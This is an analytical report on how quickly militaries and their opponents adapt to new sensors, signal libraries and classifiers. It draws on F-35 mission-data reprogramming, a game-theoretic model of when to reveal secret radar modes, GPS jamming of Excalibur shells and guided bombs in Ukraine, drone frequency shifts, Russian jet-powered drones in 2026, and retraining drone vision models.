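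Like a trained classifier, a library turns measurements into a category and depends on earlier recordings. But engineers can add an entry for a new mode without retraining a network, which avoids catastrophic forgetting. They still have to check for overlaps, because an entry broad enough to catch a new mode may also match a friendly radar. A library can also report that nothing matches, as the F-35 did, which is more useful than the confident wrong answer that a classifier with a fixed list of categories may give.

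The search instructions create another risk, because a receiver that divides its time between frequencies may seldom listen to one where the library lists no threats. The receiver could miss a reserved mode on that frequency, and the aircraft would have no unknown signal to flag or record.

### How long an update takes

Nobody has said publicly how long the SA-20 update took. The squadron was back in Utah in early May, so if the new data reached its jets while they were still in Europe, the work took less than 12 weeks. It could have taken only hours.

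Update times for other aircraft vary widely. DefenseScoop (2024) reports that an update could take weeks to months during the Cold War, because the signal had to go back to a laboratory and the fix had to return to the field. In August 2024 an American squadron announced that it had built a data file for Ukraine's donated F-16s in two weeks, according to Kyiv Post. The electronic warfare system was new to the squadron's engineers, so adding one mode to a familiar aircraft should be quicker.

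The US Air Force wants to be able to reprogram its equipment in three hours. Its 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing reprograms more than 70 types of equipment, including every F-35, the wing's commander, Colonel Josh Koslov, said in AFA's *Warfighters in Action Col. Koslov* (2023), a talk for the Air & Space Forces Association. Koslov told reporters that the service had updated its F-15s and B-52s quarterly, and called three hours "our moonshot". According to Breaking Defense (2023), in that time a frontline unit must send its recordings to the wing, people and AI programs must analyse them and work out a response, and the wing must produce new data files in the format that each kind of aircraft needs.

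By June 2024, Koslov said, more than half of the 70 systems took three hours or less to reprogram (C4ISRNET, 2024). That September the wing's next commander, Colonel Larry Fenner, said three hours was "not fast enough for me". The F-35 may not be among the quickest systems, since Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in December 2024 that Fenner was looking for tools to reprogram it and other aircraft faster.

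The three-hour figure probably applies to signals that engineers can interpret quickly. The goal covers only high-priority threats, and Koslov told C4ISRNET (2023) that some "wicked threats" take longer because his staff must work with engineers and intelligence officers to "crack the code". A mode that an enemy designed for surprise seems likely to be one of these. The Air Force also weighs speed against technical review before releasing a file, using what Air Combat Command calls a Mission Data Risk Matrix to show commanders how much risk they are accepting.

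An aircraft that could classify an unknown radar in flight would not have to wait for the laboratory in Florida. The wing's new commander hopes that machine learning or AI will help to bring data back from the front, but that would only speed up the existing process, which would still depend on the laboratory. A jet could do some of the identification itself by comparing the signal's origin with a map of known missile sites, much as Andrle relied on intelligence about the SA-20's location. It could also check the transmitter's hardware fingerprint. However, mobile launchers may have left their mapped sites, and a fingerprint recorded in one mode may not carry over to another. Even a perfect in-flight classifier would first have to receive the signal, and by then a missile might already be on its way.

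### What the test office found

A quick update can make matters worse if it contains an error, and in 2020 DOT&E doubted that the laboratory could test its work properly. The laboratory checks a load by feeding simulated radar signals into F-35 equipment. It had recently raised the number of high-fidelity signal channels on each of its two test lines from three to eight, but a 2014 study by the F-35 program office had recommended 16 to 20. With too few channels, engineers cannot recreate the crowded signals of a war against a major power. Some of the equipment also failed to deliver signals to the sensors as they would arrive in the open air.

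The program office had meanwhile cut the money for flight-testing new loads. This left only laboratory tests, which DOT&E called inadequate. The programming tools were cumbersome, and each worked only with particular versions of the aircraft's software.

DOT&E's later public reports contain much less about mission data. In *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* for 2021, DOT&E asked the program to finish defining what the laboratory needed for Block 4, the jet's current modernisation. A year later it recommended more thorough cybersecurity testing of the laboratory, and in 2024 it reported that testers had begun to probe the laboratory as an adversary would. An adversary who gained access to the laboratory's files could learn which of its radar modes the United States has recorded, and so which of its reserved modes are still secret.

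The F-35 chapter of DOT&E's latest report, the *FY 2025 Annual Report* (March 2026), doesn't discuss mission data. This doesn't show that the laboratory's problems are over, because DOT&E may have put its assessment of the mission data in the classified 2024 report that contains its findings on the jet's effectiveness.

DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II* shows how slowly the aircraft's own software changes. Version 30R08 first flew in December 2021 and was due for release in March 2023, but the program still hadn't released it more than 45 months after that first flight. In the 2025 fiscal year, testers filed 17 deficiency reports on 30R08, many of them about functions that had worked in earlier versions. If existing receivers can measure a reserved mode, engineers need only add it to the library. But if recognising the mode requires new signal processing, the fix has to wait for a software release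 like this one, and three-hour data updates would make no difference.

### When to reveal a reserved mode

The opponent has to decide when to use its secret. In *The rational timing of surprise*, the political scientist Axelrod (1979) modelled this choice for double agents, cracked codes and new weapons. Using any of these usually risks exposing it. In *Timing of cyber conflict*, Axelrod and Iliev (2014) adapted the model to software flaws that an attacker knows about and the target doesn't. The model applies just as well to a secret radar mode.

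The model has four ingredients:

- Persistence, P, is the probability that the mode will still work next year if its owner does not use it now.
- Stealth, S, is the probability that it will still work next year if its owner does use it now.
- The stakes, s, are what the owner would gain by using the mode in the current situation. The owner knows today's stakes, but only the odds of different stakes in later years.
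- The discount rate, w, makes a gain next year worth less than the same gain today. At 0.9, it is worth 90 percent as much.

The owner picks a threshold and uses the mode only when the stakes reach it. Let q be the probability that they do so in a given year, G the average stakes in those years, and V the value of having the mode. Then

V = q(G + wSV) + (1 − q)wPV

The first term covers years in which the owner uses the mode and may lose it, and the second covers years of waiting. Solving for V gives

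V = qG / [1 − wP + qw(P − S)]

Using the mode now brings s and leaves a future worth wSV, while waiting leaves a future worth wPV. The owner should therefore use the mode when s exceeds the best threshold, w(P − S)V, which is the future value lost by revealing the mode.

Take a radar mode with invented numbers. In 80 percent of years all is quiet, and using the mode would gain 1 point. In 15 percent there is a crisis, and it would gain 10. In 5 percent there is a war, and it would gain 100. An unused mode has a 90 percent chance of staying useful for another year. The defender updates its library quickly, so a used mode has only a 10 percent chance. With a discount rate of 0.9, saving the mode for war is worth

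V = 0.05 × 100 / [1 − 0.81 + 0.05 × 0.72] = 5 / 0.226 ≈ 22.1

The first column of results below compares this with the other policies. In the second column, the defender is slower and a used mode has a 60 percent chance of surviving. In the third, the defender is fast and also has good spies, so even an unused mode has only a 50 percent chance of surviving.

| When the owner uses the mode | Fast defender | Slow defender | Fast defender with good spies |
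|---|---|---|---|
| Every year | 8.0 | 15.9 | 8.0 |
| In crises and wars | 19.5 | 26.6 | 10.5 |
| Only in wars | 22.1 | 24.6 | 8.8 |

The owner does best to use the mode in crises as well as wars if the defender is slow, but to wait for war if the defender is fast. A faster defender reduces the mode's value from 26.6 to 22.1, but may also lose its chance to record the mode before war. Axelrod similarly wrote in 1979 that better observation technology might increase the potential for surprise. Good spies help the defender more in this example, cutting the mode's value to 10.5. Because the secret may not last, they also give the owner a reason to use the mode in a crisis, when the defender can learn from it with smaller losses.

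Axelrod and Iliev found the same pattern with stakes set by the roll of a die. When persistence was 0.8, raising stealth from 0.1 to 0.8 lowered the best threshold from 3 to 1. They also showed that the threshold rises when a few rare events, such as wars, matter far more than the rest. They therefore warn against judging one's own vulnerability by what an enemy does when the stakes are low. For example, an air force that has recognised every radar for ten quiet years has little evidence of how well it will recognise them when a war begins.

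The two probabilities are hard to estimate. For software, Axelrod and Iliev cite research showing that attacks through unknown flaws lasted 312 days on average. Nobody seems to have published a comparable figure for radar modes, and a government that had one would have good reason to keep it secret.

Paulson and Griffin, in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, object that the stakes are poorly defined, since politicians may regard every situation as high-stakes. They also criticise the model for leaving out losses, such as the diplomatic damage when a target discovers an attack, and for treating each year's stakes as independent of the previous year's. In their own model, gains and losses depend on time. If both stay constant or shrink steadily, the owner should use the weapon immediately or never.

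The objection about independence matters for radars because wars often follow crises. Against the slow defender described earlier, the owner did best by using the mode in a crisis. But suppose a crisis raises the chance of war in the following year from 5 to 30 percent, the year is otherwise quiet, and the usual odds apply after that. The mode would then be worth about 49 points at the start of that year. Revealing it in the crisis would lose the owner 0.9 × (0.9 − 0.6) × 49, or about 13 points, which is more than the 10 it would gain, so the owner should hold it back. A defender may therefore fail to record new modes during a crisis, especially if war looks likely.

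Another assumption in the model is that an unused mode will work when its owner needs it. Crews can't practise with it in the open, and engineers can't watch it perform against real enemy aircraft. Its owner might discover in battle that a mode unused for 20 years interferes with a newer radio nearby or confuses the operators.

### When the defender holds back an update

The defender also keeps secret which modes it can recognise. If Russian crews learned that F-35s could identify a reserved mode, they might switch to another. Identification alone reveals little, because a receiver does not transmit. The jets could have carried the SA-20 update for months without the Russians noticing. The defender reveals more when it acts on what it has identified, for instance by jamming the new mode precisely or routing a raid around a radar it should not have been able to identify.

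A defender can therefore deploy the library entry at once and save the visible response for an important battle. This is harder with a drone that attacks whatever its classifier recognises, because each attack shows the enemy what the model can do. To hide this, the defender would have to withhold the whole model, and so would not learn how well it works in the field.

Suppose the current model detects 60 percent of targets. An updated model detects 90 percent if it is sound, but has a one in five chance of a hidden flaw that reduces detection to 40 percent. If the defender saves the update for a decisive battle, expected detection is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 40 = 80 percent. If the defender fields it early, any flaw is found and repaired, but the opponent may adapt before the battle and push detection back to 60 percent. If the probability of this adaptation is a, expected detection is 90 − 30a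 percent. Holding the model back is therefore better only if a is greater than one third.

Private testing makes secrecy more attractive. If it halved the chance of a hidden flaw, the defender could expect 85 percent from the reserved model, and should hold it back once the opponent's chance of adapting exceeded one sixth. F-35 pilots told Air Force Times that they wanted more simulators partly to practise moves they don't want to show in the open. In the Pentagon's large simulator, the Joint Simulation Environment, testers completed 64 F-35 trials in September 2023 against modern threats that open-air ranges can't reproduce. The simulation had 65 known deficiencies when the trials began, according to DOT&E. Any simulation of an enemy mode that nobody has recorded would also be a guess.

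Engineers can also test a reserved model by running it beside the old one while the drone acts only on the old model's answers. Comparing both sets of answers afterwards reveals many flaws without changing the drone's behaviour, but the enemy could capture a drone with the new model on board.

A defender who holds back a better model also misses the additional targets it would have found in the meantime. In peacetime that loss is close to zero. In a war with daily attacks, waiting ten weeks means ten weeks at 60 percent detection instead of 90, unless the opponent would have adapted to the better model sooner. This makes holding a model back for long less attractive in Ukraine, where both sides have to keep changing their drones' frequencies to keep the drones usable.

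## How fast opponents adapt: jamming and drones in Ukraine

The common claim that new weapons in Ukraine stop working within weeks is based mostly on cases involving radio links and satellite guidance, and hardly any of these cases involve a trained classifier. A GPS-guided shell, for example, fails when a jammer drowns out the satellite signals, and retraining would not help.

The cases are still useful because the opponent's side of the cycle is similar. Russian forces had to find something that defeated each new weapon and spread it along the front, as they would have to against a classifier. The cases are a poorer guide to how long a defender needs to respond, since replacing a receiver is different from retraining a model. They may also make evasion look faster than it would be against a classifier, because Russia entered the war with jammers already built, whereas no army had a stock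 of paint schemes for fooling neural networks.

In this section, "the defender" means the side whose equipment stops working. That is usually Ukraine, either because Russia jams its shells or because Russian drones get around its jammers.

### Excalibur shells

Excalibur is an American 155-millimetre artillery shell. The crew enters the target's coordinates before firing, and the shell steers towards them using GPS and an inertial system, which estimates the shell's position from its movements. Ukraine fired Excalibur from American howitzers at guns and armoured vehicles about 15 to 24 miles away.

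Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, gave Congress the best-known figures in March 2024. In *Too Critical to Fail*, as quoted on the blog Isegoria, Patt (2024) wrote that Excalibur was 70 percent effective when Ukraine first used it and 6 percent effective six weeks later, after the Russians had adapted their jamming. He added that a new weapon stays at its peak for only about two weeks before countermeasures emerge.

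Confidential Ukrainian assessments describe a slower decline. The Washington Post reported in May 2024 that more than half of the shells hit their targets in early 2023, and that the rate fell below 10 percent over the next several months. The New York Times saw one of the assessments, in which, according to Kyiv Post, the hit rate was 55 percent in January 2023 and 6 percent in August. These figures come from nearly 3,000 shells that Ukraine fired on the Kherson, Kharkiv and Bakhmut fronts.

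Both accounts end at 6 percent, so Patt may have used the same data, but they differ on whether the fall took six weeks or seven months. If a defender has an update delay of eight weeks, the earlier formula for an opponent that reacts to each fix implies that the model works 43 percent of the time when the opponent adapts in six weeks, and 79 percent when it adapts in 30 weeks.

Both could be right if jamming reached the fronts at different times. Suppose crews fire equally often on three fronts, and jamming begins in week 0 on one, week 10 on another and week 20 on the last. On each front, the hit rate falls from 55 percent to 6 percent in six weeks. The average across the fronts is still 39 percent after six weeks and doesn't reach 6 percent until week 26. Crews on each front would see the hit rate fall over six weeks, while the army's overall records would show a decline over half a year.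 One commander in the Donetsk region did tell The New York Times that his unit had stopped using Excalibur in early 2023, when the overall hit rate was still high.

Seven months is the better estimate for the whole front, because adaptation time includes the time it takes to spread a countermeasure through the forces. A battery that faces the first jammers has much less time.

The low figure for August is uncertain because crews fired far fewer shells late in the period and nobody saw where many of them landed. If observers had watched 50 shells land and three had hit, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 17 percent. Even 17 percent is far below 55 percent, so the small sample alone can't explain the drop. A change in targets might explain part of it, because Ukraine's counteroffensive was under way by August and its gunners were presumably firing at positions with more jammers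 around them.

Jamming may not be the only cause either. Kyiv Post notes that a shell will also miss if the crew has the wrong coordinates or height for the target, and that crews may have rushed the time-consuming programming. Guided shells from other Western countries also lost accuracy, including some that don't use GPS, and The Washington Post found no explanation. Harder targets or less practised crews could explain it, since they would have affected every kind of shell.

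The reported costs don't quite match the hit rates. A person familiar with the Ukrainian report told The New York Times that in the worst case one shell in 19 hit, and that the cost of a successful strike rose from $300,000 to $1.9 million. The worst-case figures imply a price of about $100,000 per shell. At that price, each hit would cost about $180,000 at a hit rate of 55 percent, and a cost of $300,000 per hit would mean that one shell in three hit. The analysts may have counted successful strikes and hits differently.

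Ukraine's gunners didn't get a working fix for the jamming. The United States stopped supplying Excalibur in late 2023, and by then most crews had gone back to ordinary shells.

### Guided bombs

The Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM) is a kit that turns an unguided bomb into a guided one. *Jamming JDAM*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, explains why jamming affects it. GPS signals are extremely weak after travelling some 20,000 kilometres from the satellite. By RUSI's rough figures, Russia's R-330Zh jammer can deliver a signal more than ten million times as strong from 30 kilometres away. A military receiver accepts only encrypted GPS signals, but enough noise can stop it from picking those up. The bomb must then rely on its inertial system, which can steer it to within about 30 metres of the target instead of 5.

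According to The Washington Post, the bombs surprised the Russians in February 2023. Success rates fell within weeks, and bombs missed by 20 metres to more than a kilometre. The United States and the manufacturers delivered more resistant guidance systems in May. The Russians stepped up their jamming over the summer, and the hit rate was lowest in July.

The Russians therefore needed weeks to counter the original bomb and about two months to make the improved one less effective. The American fix arrived about three months after the bomb's first use. The Russians were quick partly because they already had a suitable jammer in service, the R-330Zh, which covers frequencies from 100 megahertz to 2 gigahertz, including those of GPS. They only had to put enough jammers near likely targets.

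Jamming has drawbacks that may slow its spread. A powerful jammer is easy to locate, so Ukrainian artillery can fire at it. The jammer can also disrupt the Russians' own radios and satellite navigation. An army that paints its trucks to fool a classifier faces neither problem, so camouflage could spread more easily than jamming once someone finds a pattern that works.

The formula for a reacting opponent would be too pessimistic about the bombs. If the Russians took four weeks to adapt and the Americans took eight weeks to respond, the weapon would work a third of the time under the formula. More than 60 percent of the bombs hit their targets for much of the year. In the formula, a weapon either works or is useless, but jamming only made the bombs less accurate, and the Russians couldn't protect every target. A classifier would probably degrade in a similar way. Stripes might hide a truck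 from only some angles, and some trucks would never get them.

Other weapons lasted longer. HIMARS, an American rocket launcher, was very successful in 2022 and ran into serious trouble only in the second year of the war. One senior Ukrainian official told The Washington Post that jamming had by then made it completely ineffective. Kyiv still considers the rockets effective, although jamming can push them 50 feet or more off target. Nearly 90 percent of the GBU-39 small bombs that Ukraine dropped from aircraft hit their targets, but that figure covers at most five months of use. Britain's Storm Shadow missile uses GPS but can also navigate by comparing the ground below it with a stored map. This makes it similar to the broad model in the truck game, which loses less when the opponent moves last.

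### The frequency shift of July 2024

Pilots steer most small drones by radio, and a jammer blocks the signal by broadcasting noise on the same frequency. Each jammer covers only certain frequencies, much as a classifier covers only the categories in its training data.

*Fighting the war in Ukraine on the electromagnetic spectrum* (2025), an article from The Economist, reports that one July, Russian drones in the southern Donbas suddenly switched from the usual 700–1,000 megahertz to 400–500 megahertz, where Ukraine's jammers had no effect. The drones flew deep behind Ukrainian lines, cut off units, and destroyed tens of vehicles a day. Ukraine stabilised the situation weeks later, once it had understood the change and obtained jammers that worked at 500 megahertz. The article doesn't give the year, but it was almost certainly 2024, because the article mentions fibre-optic drones first seen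 in spring 2024 and was in circulation by March 2025.

At 20 vehicles a day, Ukraine would have lost 140 for every week it waited for the new jammers.

*Ukrainska Pravda*'s "A shield against FPV drones" quotes a Ukrainian electronic warfare officer with the call sign Istek, who examined the chip from a drone that his unit had failed to jam. The chip supported every frequency from 300 to 1,100 megahertz, so the Russians could move the drone anywhere in that range by updating its firmware (the software built into a device). To respond, Istek's unit would have to order new jammers in batches, and it could never get all it needed at once.

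The Russians may have prepared for longer than the sudden switch suggests. Andrey Liscovich of the Ukraine Defence Fund, a non-profit, told The Economist that ready-made components are harder to find for frequencies well below the mobile-phone bands. If the drones needed new radios, the Russians must have bought and fitted them before July, and the Ukrainians saw only the last step, as they would with a radar mode an enemy had reserved for war. Measuring adaptation time from the first drone on a new frequency would then make the opponent look faster than it was.

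Istek's inspection of the chip shows the Ukrainians which frequencies a drone can use without new hardware, so they can order jammers for those frequencies before the Russians switch to them. Similarly, in the game of the bomber and the ship, the bomber knows which points the ship can reach before the bomb lands.

Defenders still have to cover the old frequencies. In 2025 Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian specialist in military radio, found that in one part of the front about 20 percent of Russian drones flew at 400–490 megahertz, 30 percent at 720–1,020 megahertz, and the rest at 2.1–2.3 gigahertz. A jammer covering only one of these bands would have stopped at most half of them. Spreading drones across bands has the same effect as painting trucks so that some have one signature and some have another. The Economist describes vehicles that carry half a dozen antennas to protect against different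 drones, with each antenna drawing a lot of power.

More flexible equipment could reduce the defender's delay. The Ukrainian company Kvertus sells a sensor that picks up signals within 25 kilometres and passes them to a jammer, whose software produces noise on the right frequency. Such a system could follow a drone to a new frequency without new hardware, if the jammer covers that frequency. In 2025 the Kvertus jammer covered 300 to 1,500 megahertz, so it could not have jammed the half of the drones that Beskrestnov found above 2 gigahertz.

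Even the right jammer can fail if soldiers set it up badly. Anatolii Khrapchynskyi of Piranha Tech, another Ukrainian manufacturer, told Ukrainska Pravda that soldiers had hidden antennas in metal boxes, which makes them useless, or put them under nets that block the signal. A soldier can learn to use the equipment in six days, but the army had no way of training everyone who needed it. Istek added that few units keep detailed records of their jammers, so it is hard for headquarters to know which units still need a new frequency. A retrained classifier has an advantage here, because soldiers can benefit from a software update without having to aim an antenna.

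### Eight weeks, or three to six months

At a 2023 electronic warfare conference, officers estimated that drones and counter-drone equipment needed an upgrade about every eight weeks. Breaking Defense's *'They're also learning'* (2023) quotes Air Commodore Blythe Crawford of Britain's Royal Air Force as saying that a developer who releases version 1.1 has eight weeks before version 1.2 is due. Captain Iaroslav Kalinin, a Ukrainian reserve officer and entrepreneur, told the audience that everything in his presentation would be obsolete within two months.

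Later estimates are similar or a little longer. Major Dmytro Tolstoluzhsky of Ukraine's defence ministry told The Economist that drones or jamming change in a major way every eight to 12 weeks. Patt told The New York Times that a radio in Ukraine lasts about three months before it needs reprogramming or replacing. At a forum in September 2026, Maria Berlinska, who heads the Victory Drones project, said that front-line technology can change within several months, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months*. She wanted engineers to forecast Russian developments six to 12 months ahead.

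All of these people were well placed to judge, but none of them cited a count of actual changes. They were also describing different things. Crawford's eight weeks is the interval between updates, which doesn't measure delay. The navy in the earlier example released a model every week, but from data that was three months old.

Defense.info's *Russian Learning from Ukrainian Drone Warfare* (2025) estimates that Russian changes consistently follow Ukrainian ones by three to six months, but doesn't explain how it arrived at this. The same article puts the Russian response time at a month or more in early 2023 and two or three days by 2024 and 2025. It also says Russia intercepts 85 to 90 percent of Ukraine's "Shahed-type" drones, although the Shahed is the Iranian design that Russia fires at Ukraine.

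The conflicting times would make sense if a single unit could respond in days while the whole army took months, but Defense.info doesn't make that distinction. If Ukraine made an important change every eight weeks and Russia took three to six months to answer each one, every Russian answer would arrive after the Ukrainians had moved on. Yet Breaking Defense put Ukraine's losses in 2023 at 5,000 to 10,000 drones a month, many of them presumably to jamming. Either most of the eight-week changes were small, or Russia's older methods still worked against many drones.

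### Jet-powered drones in 2026

Russia's long-range Shahed drones, which it calls Gerans, originally had propellers and flew at about 185 kilometres an hour. By 2026 Ukraine could stop around 95 percent of them, relying heavily on cheap interceptor drones. Russia responded by building versions with jet engines. These fly at around 400 kilometres an hour, according to Ukraine's defence ministry, and Mukhina (2026), in *Russia's first Shaheds flew at about 185 km/h*, reports a Ukrainian lawmaker's warning that the newest may reach 1,000. If a sensor detects a drone 40 kilometres away, defenders have 13 minutes to stop it at 185 kilometres an hour, six minutes at 400, and less than two and a half at 1,000.

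This case shows how quickly a whole air defence can adapt, and it has far better data than the other cases. Most of the problem, however, is unrelated to classification. For example, recognising a drone more accurately does not help an interceptor that is too slow to catch it.

Russia launched 2,800 jet-powered drones at Ukraine in August, eight times as many as in June, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Increases Jet-Powered Drone Attacks on Ukraine Eightfold, Launching 2,800 in August*, which implies about 350 in June. Jet drones were therefore not new in August, and it was their larger number that strained Ukraine's defences.

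*How Russia and Ukraine Keep Revising Their Weapons* (Muchitsch, 2026) reports that Ukraine stopped 50 to 60 percent of the jet drones in summer, 66 percent in October, and 77.4 percent in the week of November 22–28. Official figures broadly support this. ZN.ua's *Майже 1500 реактивних «шахедів» за місяць* (2026) gives the Ukrainian air force's count for August. The 66 percent comes from the Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (2026), and the count of 2,688 comes from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026).

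| Period in 2026 | Jet drones launched | Shot down | Share | Not shot down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | about 2,800 | almost 1,500 | about 53% | about 1,300 |
| September | 2,730 | about 1,500 | 55% | about 1,230 |
| October | about 4,045 | 2,688 | 66% | about 1,360 |
| November 22–28 | 1,126 | 871 | 77% | 255 |

Russia launched about 4,045 jet drones in October, a number calculated from other reported figures. The General Staff reported 6,473 Shaheds of all kinds, of which Ukraine destroyed 4,859, including 66 percent of the jet drones and 89 percent of the others. The ministry counted 2,688 jet drones destroyed, and only a launch total close to 4,045 fits both sets of figures.

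The September figures are less certain. The table uses President Zelensky's figures, as reported in *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* (Fenbert, 2026). But *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 4,700 air targets in September* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) gives 1,935 jet drones shot down, which would be 71 percent of the 2,730 that Zelensky said Russia launched. If that count were right, the share Ukraine shot down would have fallen in October.

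Myronyshena (2026), in *Ukraine intercepting more Russian Geran-4 jet-powered drones, General Staff says*, reports an October 27 statement from the General Staff that Ukraine had intercepted nearly 60 percent of Geran-4s, one of the jet models, over the previous three months. The average from August to October is 59 percent using Zelensky's figures for September and 64 percent using the ministry's. The periods and drone types don't match exactly, but the General Staff's figure fits better with Zelensky's number and with a steady improvement.

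The recovery was still incomplete at the beginning of December. Ukraine's rate had fallen about 42 percentage points by August from the 95 percent it achieved with propeller drones. It had regained 24 of those points by late November, so recovering a little over half of the loss took more than three months. On December 6 the commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, said that Ukraine was stopping at least 80 percent.

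Ukraine shot down a larger share of Russia's jet drones in October than in August, but slightly more got through because Russia launched so many more. Muchitsch argues that Ukraine had already eroded much of the drones' advantage by the time Russian factories had greatly expanded production. Even so, at the pace of late November, about 1,090 a month would still get past, whereas Russia launched only about 350 in all of June. An opponent can make up for a lower success rate by increasing production, and a defender who tracks only its detection rate would miss this.

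Much of the improvement seems to have come from using existing weapons differently. According to Drapatyi, F-16s bring down 40 percent of the jet drones. The General Staff also credited other fighter aircraft, anti-aircraft guns, and mobile teams with machine guns and shoulder-fired missiles. New interceptor drones had shot down dozens in tests by late October, when the monthly total was in the thousands.

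This raises doubts about how long the recovery can last. If F-16s accounted for 40 percent of the 871 drones that Ukraine shot down in the week of November 22–28, they destroyed about 350. At one missile per drone, that would take about 350 missiles a week, and Drapatyi said air-to-air missiles were in short supply. In September, *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones* (Vivdych, 2026) described the main danger of jet drones as the threat they posed to the cheap layer of Ukraine's defences. Replacing that layer with fighter aircraft restores the interception rate at a much higher cost.

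Russia has also kept changing how it uses the drones. *Silent final approach may let Russian jet drones slip past* (Vivdych, 2026) reports an assessment by the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, that jet drones may be evading some of Ukraine's acoustic sensors by flying silently on their final approach. An adviser to Zelensky denied a rumour among Ukrainian soldiers that the drones carried an extra electric motor. The drones may instead glide with their engines off.

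This case is the closest to evading a classifier, because it changes what a sensor picks up. Retraining on new recordings can teach a model that recognises the sound of propellers to recognise jets, but it can't help the model detect a drone that makes almost no noise. The defender then needs radar or cameras. A wrong diagnosis, such as the rumour about the motor, could also waste time, since engineers might search wreckage for a part that doesn't exist.

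### What each side had to change

The speed of a change depends partly on what kind of change it is:

| What had to change | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Tactics | Jet drones approach silently | Possible on the next flight |
| Settings | Drones move to a frequency their radios already cover | Abrupt, once the radios are in place |
| Software | Engineers reprogram a radio | Needed about every three months |
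| Hardware | Ukraine obtains jammers for 500 megahertz | Weeks |
| Production | Russia launches eight times as many jet drones | Two months, after an unknown build-up |

Some cases belong in more than one row. The Washington Post describes the American fix for guided bombs both as a patch and as improved systems, so it could have been software, hardware or both. The Russian frequency shift required only new settings if the drones' radios already covered 400 megahertz. Otherwise, it required new hardware.

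The speed of adaptation depends at least as much on whether the equipment already exists as on the kind of change. Russia could respond to guided bombs within weeks because it already had the jammers. Ukraine could obtain jammers for 500 megahertz within weeks because its manufacturers were already making thousands of jammers a month. But The Economist found that spectrum analysers, small boxes that show which frequencies are in use, took eight months to arrive because only three companies in the United States and Germany made them. Equipping the whole front would have cost perhaps $10 million, so money was not the main obstacle.

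Tactics can change fastest locally but still take a long time to spread. Ukrainian crews learned to destroy known Russian jammers with drones before firing HIMARS rockets. This required no new equipment, but someone had to find the jammers, a drone team had to hit them, and the rocket crews had to wait until that was done. A general order can't put all of this in place on every part of the front.

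The Russians had the advantage in the frequency shift because the Ukrainians needed new hardware to respond. With a classifier, the defender could have the advantage, because it updates software while its opponent repaints trucks. If the defender already has the right data and a quick way to install updates, it may respond in less time than the opponent needs to repaint its fleet. Evasion through tactics is harder to keep up with, because a crew that finds it can avoid detection by parking close to a building can tell every other crew that evening.

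### Which cases become public

Weapons probably fail quickly less often than the published cases suggest, because a shell whose hit rate falls from 55 percent to 6 percent is more newsworthy than a bomb whose hit rate stays at 90 percent. The Washington Post reported the GBU-39's success in an article about weapons that jamming had defeated. A fair estimate of adaptation time would start from a list of every new weapon used in Ukraine, including those the Russians never countered, but no such list seems to be public.

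Early results also tend to overstate a weapon's effectiveness. The best crews may get it first and choose suitable targets, against an enemy who has taken no precautions. Results would then decline somewhat even if the enemy did nothing, as ordinary crews began to use the weapon on harder targets. Patt's two-week peak could therefore reflect this change in crews and targets as well as Russian countermeasures.

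The people who supply the figures have their own interests. The Ukrainian officials who spoke to The Washington Post about jamming hoped to draw attention to their forces' needs, which gave them a reason to stress the failures. An American defence official told the newspaper that the Pentagon and manufacturers had sometimes provided solutions within hours or days, but gave no examples. Jammer manufacturers benefit if customers believe last year's models are useless.

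Ukraine's air defence figures have the opposite bias, since the government wants to reassure its citizens and show its allies that their weapons are working. The General Staff said in October that interception rates had reached 80 percent in some attacks, but gave no rate for the Geran-5, which flies higher and faster than the Geran-4. The overall rate can therefore change with the mix of drones even if Ukraine's defences stay the same. If Ukraine stopped 80 percent of Geran-4s and 40 percent of Geran-5s, the combined rate would be 70 percent if a quarter of the drones were Geran-5s and 78 percent if 5 percent were.

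The terms used for success also vary. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*, reports that Ukraine shot down 77 percent of jet drones and "neutralized" 91 percent of slower ones in the same week. "Neutralized" can include drones that jamming sent off course. If some jet drones also went off course, the gap in success rates is smaller than 14 points.

Russia publishes even less. *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (Owl Insight, 2026) reports that the Russian defence ministry claimed to have destroyed 15,848 Ukrainian drones in November 2026, but the ministry reports only the drones it says it brought down. Without the number Ukraine launched, nobody can tell whether Russia is getting better or worse at stopping them. The evidence on adaptation in this war therefore mostly covers how quickly Russia defeats Ukrainian equipment and how quickly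 Ukraine recovers, with very little on how long Russia takes to recover when Ukraine changes something.

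## Retraining machine vision on battlefield data

Jamming also led both armies to put trained vision models on their drones, because a drone that can follow a tank by camera doesn't need its pilot's radio signal for the last part of the flight. Troops respond by hiding vehicles, repainting them and setting out decoys. These tactics can cause classifier errors that new training data can correct, which makes this the closest real case to the truck game. Ukraine is the defender in most of the evidence because it has published much more about its models than Russia has.

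### Small models for cheap drones

Kateryna Bondar found in her March 2025 study for CSIS that Ukrainian companies train small models on small datasets instead of one large model for everything. One reason is that a drone's cheap computer can't run a large network on live video. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells a guidance module with a camera and a computer for $50 to $100. Small networks also take less time to retrain, and they can be more accurate if each has a narrow task. The Avengers, a team that builds AI for Delta, the Ukrainian military's digital battlefield map, got much better results on drone footage from specialised models than from a single general one.

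The Avengers started as volunteers in 2022, when Russian columns were driving through northern Ukraine, and trained models on footage from fixed cameras along main roads. After the Russians withdrew from the north, most of that traffic stopped. The new footage came from drones, which showed vehicles from other angles and at many sizes and resolutions. This change of camera made the roadside models much less useful, even though the Russians had not disguised anything.

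The number of pixels a target covers depends heavily on the camera. At 500 metres, an analogue drone camera that records 720 pixels across a 120-degree view captures a width of about 1,730 metres, so a 7-metre truck is only about 3 pixels long. A digital camera with 1,920 pixels and a 40-degree view would show the same truck about 18 pixels long at 1,000 metres. A model trained on the digital camera's images could not recognise the truck in the analogue camera's image.

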